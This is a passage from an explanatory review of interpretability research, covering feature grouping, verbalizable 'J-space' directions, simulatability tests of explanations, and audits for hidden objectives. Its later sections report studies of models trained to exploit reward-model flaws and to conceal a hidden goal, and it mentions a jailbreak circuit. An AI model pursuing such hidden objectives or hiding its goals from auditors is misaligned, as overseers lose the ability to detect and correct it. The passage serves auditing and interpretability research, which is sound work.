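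*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on what the features seem to mean. It describes each feature by the inputs that influence it and the outputs it influences, then groups features by these profiles. A language model writes an explanation for each group, and the system scores the explanation by simulation. The method recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it also found groups responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice, and steering those groups affected the behaviour. For 36 + 59, this grouping should help separate the lookup feature from a feature for sums ending in 5, since the two have different inputs.

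### Which representations a model can put into words

A year after the addition study, researchers at Anthropic looked more generally at what a model can report about its own processing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find directions in the activations that dispose a model to say particular words. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to an activation would change the model's final activations, at that token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J. For an activation vector h at that layer, the calculation is

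word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. The averaging separates words that the model could output in a suitable context from those that it happens to output in one text. Each direction already corresponds to a token, so no one has to write a label for it.

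When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few such directions the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic says in its summary that simple facts and grammar don't depend on the J-space. But once "France" is active there, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent.

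The comparison with people comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a similarity of function. The brain's architecture relies on feedback loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic during the study, which changed partly in response to their queries, so their view is informed but not fully independent.

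The J-space suggests that the model might misdescribe its addition because its estimate and last-digit features belong to the processing that it cannot report. This is still a guess, partly because the method looks only for single-token concepts. It could miss "a sum near 92" and "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which are longer than one token, even if the model could report them.

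A longer problem would be a fairer test. When Claude 3.5 Haiku works out (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" but also feed the steps that lead to 27. Since 9 is a single token, researchers could check whether it appears in the J-space before the model answers, and whether replacing it there with 8 changes the answer to 24. Even if both happened, the model's account of how it got the 9 could still be wrong. A model that is about to explain a sum may well have "carry" in its J-space even if it didn't add by carrying.

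## Whether feature explanations help people predict and investigate a model

A trace of how a model adds 36 and 59 can be accurate without being useful to anyone. Explanations are meant to help people, so we can also judge features by whether people who see them understand the model better than people who don't. Seeing the features might help people predict the model's answers more accurately or find a problem they would otherwise have missed.

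### Accuracy with and without an explanation

Simulatability is how well someone can predict what a model will do on new inputs. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers calculate its gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a classifier sorts short biographies by occupation. People who have seen some of its decisions predict 62% of new ones correctly. If they also see explanations of the earlier decisions, they predict 70%, a gain of 8 percentage points. The 70% alone would be weak evidence that the explanations help, because people can predict many decisions just by guessing the person's actual occupation.

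An explanation can also inflate the gain by revealing the answer. If each new biography came with the note "this text activates the surgeon feature", people could copy the occupation and perhaps get 95% right. The gain would be 33 points, but they would be no better at predicting decisions without a note. Researchers can avoid this by explaining only the examples people learn from.

There seems to be no published study in which people predict a language model's behaviour with and without access to its sparse features. The closest evidence comes from experiments that use another language model in place of people.

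### ConSim's ranking of methods

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of text classifiers in this way. The classifiers sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by whether they were positive, and tweets by emotion. The researchers used five methods to break down each classifier's activations just before the output. One was a sparse autoencoder, and another was non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which also rebuilds activations by adding up directions but allows no negative numbers.

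They mostly described each component by the five words that activated it most. For one component of a biography classifier, the words were "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". For another, they were "faith", "elizabeth", "henry", "kelly" and "london", from which most readers would learn very little.

The stand-in, GPT-4o mini, received these descriptions and a rough indication of how much each component counted for or against each class. In some versions, it also received 20 texts with the classifier's decisions. It then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a stand-in that labeled each text correctly would predict its decisions poorly.

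Across more than 23,000 experiments, NMF ranked first. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for finding statistically independent components. The classifier's own neurons came fourth, and giving no explanation came fifth. The other two methods, which pack as much of the variation as possible into a few directions, did worse than no explanation.

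NMF's first place comes from only two of the five classifiers, which the researchers had modified so that their activations were never negative. Neurons also ranked above sparse features on those two, but below them on the three unmodified classifiers, so whether sparse features are better than neurons may depend on the network. Poché and colleagues used an early type of sparse autoencoder and think their results probably underestimate the method.

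A ranking doesn't show how large the gains are. When GPT-4o mini was given the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to its accuracy. They clearly helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with placeholders such as "Class_0".

The evidence that people would rank the methods the same way is also weak. Poché and colleagues cite an earlier study in which conclusions drawn from language models tended to agree with those from human participants, but acknowledge that there is no proof of this for their ranking. Two of Google's Gemini models gave similar rankings on a subset of the experiments, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one model standing in for people. But language models could agree with each other because they all use the same shortcuts.

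### Stand-ins that can do without the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts. They used different classifiers, six datasets instead of four, and ten times as many random selections of texts. They also replaced NMF with a variant that works on unmodified classifiers and used four open models as stand-ins.

The ranking was broadly the same as before, with sparse autoencoders first, ahead of ICA and the NMF variant, and the same two methods near the bottom. But with real class names, sparse autoencoders led the other methods by less than two points on average. Compared with no explanation, they generally raised accuracy by one to three points for three of the stand-ins. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, explanations mostly reduced accuracy.

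The likely reason is that the stand-ins were classifying the texts themselves. Given only the class names, without examples or explanations, they matched more than 70% of the classifier's decisions on several datasets. Always giving the right answer would match only 50%, since the classifier was wrong on half the texts. To reach 70%, a stand-in must share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which is plausible if the same texts are hard for both.

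On one set of film reviews, this strategy failed. Given only the class names, every stand-in labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly, but their predictions matched the classifier only about half the time, no better than chance. Explicitly telling the stand-ins to reproduce the classifier's decisions, even where their own answers would differ, generally made their predictions worse.

The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's description of the main component for dentists included words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". One of the lowest-ranked methods gave only "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that someone was *not* a dentist. Average accuracy was 71.2% with both methods, although a person would presumably learn more from the first description.

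Poché and colleagues found that explanations can reveal the class names, which are hidden to stop the stand-in from classifying the texts directly. They tested an explanation designed to contain no information about how the classifier decides. It treats each class as its own concept, so it describes Class_0 as "surgeon". This explanation scored highest, 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above sparse autoencoders, which puts the gain from sparse features at about 11.6 points. A stand-in could achieve much of that gain by reading "Dentistry" and "teeth", inferring that the class is dentists, and classifying the texts itself.

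ConSim's ranking is therefore fairly reproducible, but it may measure how clearly each method's words reveal the class names. The critique doesn't show that stand-ins ignore the explanations altogether, since the clearest gains came from texts about easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where knowing the class names helps less. The stand-ins were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without first reasoning in writing. Larger models might make better use of the explanations.

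A stricter test would show the stand-in the real class names and score its predictions only on texts that the classifier gets wrong. To do better than someone who knows only the names, the stand-in would then have to learn from the explanation what mistakes the classifier makes.

### When a model explains itself in prose

A model can also explain its answer in ordinary language, without any features. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, each time after seeing its answer to a related question. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of the answer they had seen, and then with it.

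Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions at each stage, that is about 14 more correct ones, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may come from considering the question a second time, but overall the explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

The participants' comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant could apply the eligibility condition to a follow-up question about who is guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a plausible detail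 leading people away from a correct prediction.

They also gave the task to two language models as stand-ins for people. The average gain was about 15 points for the stronger model and 31 for the weaker one, compared with 2 for people. The comparison is loose, because the language models' averages include explanations from two other models. The language models could apparently also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people answered, a stand-in's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%, so ConSim's results may not hold for people.

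In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using GPT-5 mini in place of people. Given an open model's answer to one question about a Wikipedia passage, GPT-5 mini predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some explanations were feature attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer. These "features" are pieces of text, unlike those of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions for the three models they explained.

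| Explanation of the first answer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| The model's justification after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential part of the passage, reworded by a language model | about 2 |
| The most influential word, quoted in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

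Fluent prose was therefore not an advantage in itself, since a bare quotation did much better than the reworded version.

Most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning depended little on which model produced the reasoning. GPT-5 mini gained an average of 18.2 points when it used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, compared with 20.3 points when it used those models' own reasoning. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which helps predict any competent reader's answers about the passage. Researchers could run the same check on explanations built from sparse features by giving the predictor features from a different model.

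These results don't establish that written explanations are better than features at explaining models. When Poché and colleagues compared the two on classifiers, sparse features gave small gains and written explanations gave no reliable gain. But a separate language model wrote those explanations, so they were not the classifier's own account of its decisions. A direct comparison would require people to predict the same model's behavior from its features and from its own reasoning.

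### Searching for a hidden objective

Investigating a model without knowing what might be wrong with it is a different task from predicting its answers to set questions. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of investigation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents describing made-up flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things the training had never rewarded.

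Four teams who did not know about the model's hidden objective looked for anything concerning in the model. Three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

Features can therefore be part of a successful audit, but the game does not show how much they contributed, because the losing team also lacked the model's weights and its training data, which included documents that described the flaws. Researchers could isolate the contribution of features by giving every team the weights and the data, but only half the teams the features.

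Lindsey and colleagues later applied circuit tracing to a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a similar hidden goal. Although the model avoided revealing the goal when asked, they found mechanisms for pursuing it built into the model's representation of its "Assistant" character. This is encouraging, but they already knew the goal, so they knew which features would be significant. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have to notice those features among millions of others.

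Tools can make that search easier. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and a dictionary of 16,384 features for each, or about 426,000 features in all. A researcher types in a concept, and the tool suggests layers and features whose descriptions are similar to it. The researcher can then enter new text to see whether a feature responds, and steer the feature to see how the output changes. Li and colleagues include these checks because features do not automatically match human concepts. A search for "interest", for instance, could mean interest rates, hobbies or attention.

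However, the search starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind, so someone who searches for "deception" might never discover a model's tendency to add chocolate to recipes.

### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts researchers don't already know to look for. When researchers know which concept they want, simpler methods often do better. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than those trained on the model's ordinary activations. This is unsurprising, because the features are calculated from those activations and can't contain information the activations lack.

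But if researchers don't know which concept matters, they can't train a classifier for it. A dictionary gives them a list of candidates to search. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if researchers could not have named it in advance as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar.

For example, Movva and colleagues studied what makes people click on news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder on vector representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks." Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

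The same approach can reveal problems in a model's training. When Movva and colleagues applied it to data on which answers people prefer, they found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected those emphasising environmental sustainability. Tjuatja and Neubig compared two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better with archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", which few people would have thought to test.

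Peng and colleagues argue that such discoveries don't require reliable features. Once a feature has led researchers to a hypothesis about surprise, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the feature. An unreliable feature would do more harm if someone used it to detect surprise or to steer a model.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 headlines express surprise, and that people click on 3% of those and 2% of the others. A feature with low recall might be active on only 400 of the surprising headlines and on nothing else. If those 400 are typical, the click rate is 3% when the feature is active and about 2.2% when it is inactive. That difference is close to the true one, although it is harder to distinguish from chance with only 400 headlines. A feature with low precision might be active on all 2,000 surprising headlines and on 6,000 others. The click rates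 are then 2.25% when it is active and 2% when it is inactive, and a researcher might overlook the feature.

So a feature can help researchers discover a concept even if it matches that concept poorly, especially if the problem is low recall, as long as they can notice the pattern from it. They can rule out false leads with later checks, but those checks won't uncover a concept that no feature led them to notice.

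Some discoveries about a model need a much closer match between feature and concept. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that reading. As Peng and colleagues point out, if the feature had been active for all animals, it would have been difficult to tell whether the model was planning or improvising. Labelling the text would not have helped, because the model had not yet written "rabbit".

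Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may yet become competitive at acting on known concepts, and that some researchers may consider this more important than discovering unknown ones. For an auditor, the two tasks are connected. A feature that roughly matches a concept can raise a suspicion, which the auditor can then test by other means. Finding no suspicious feature is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because feature dictionaries are incomplete.
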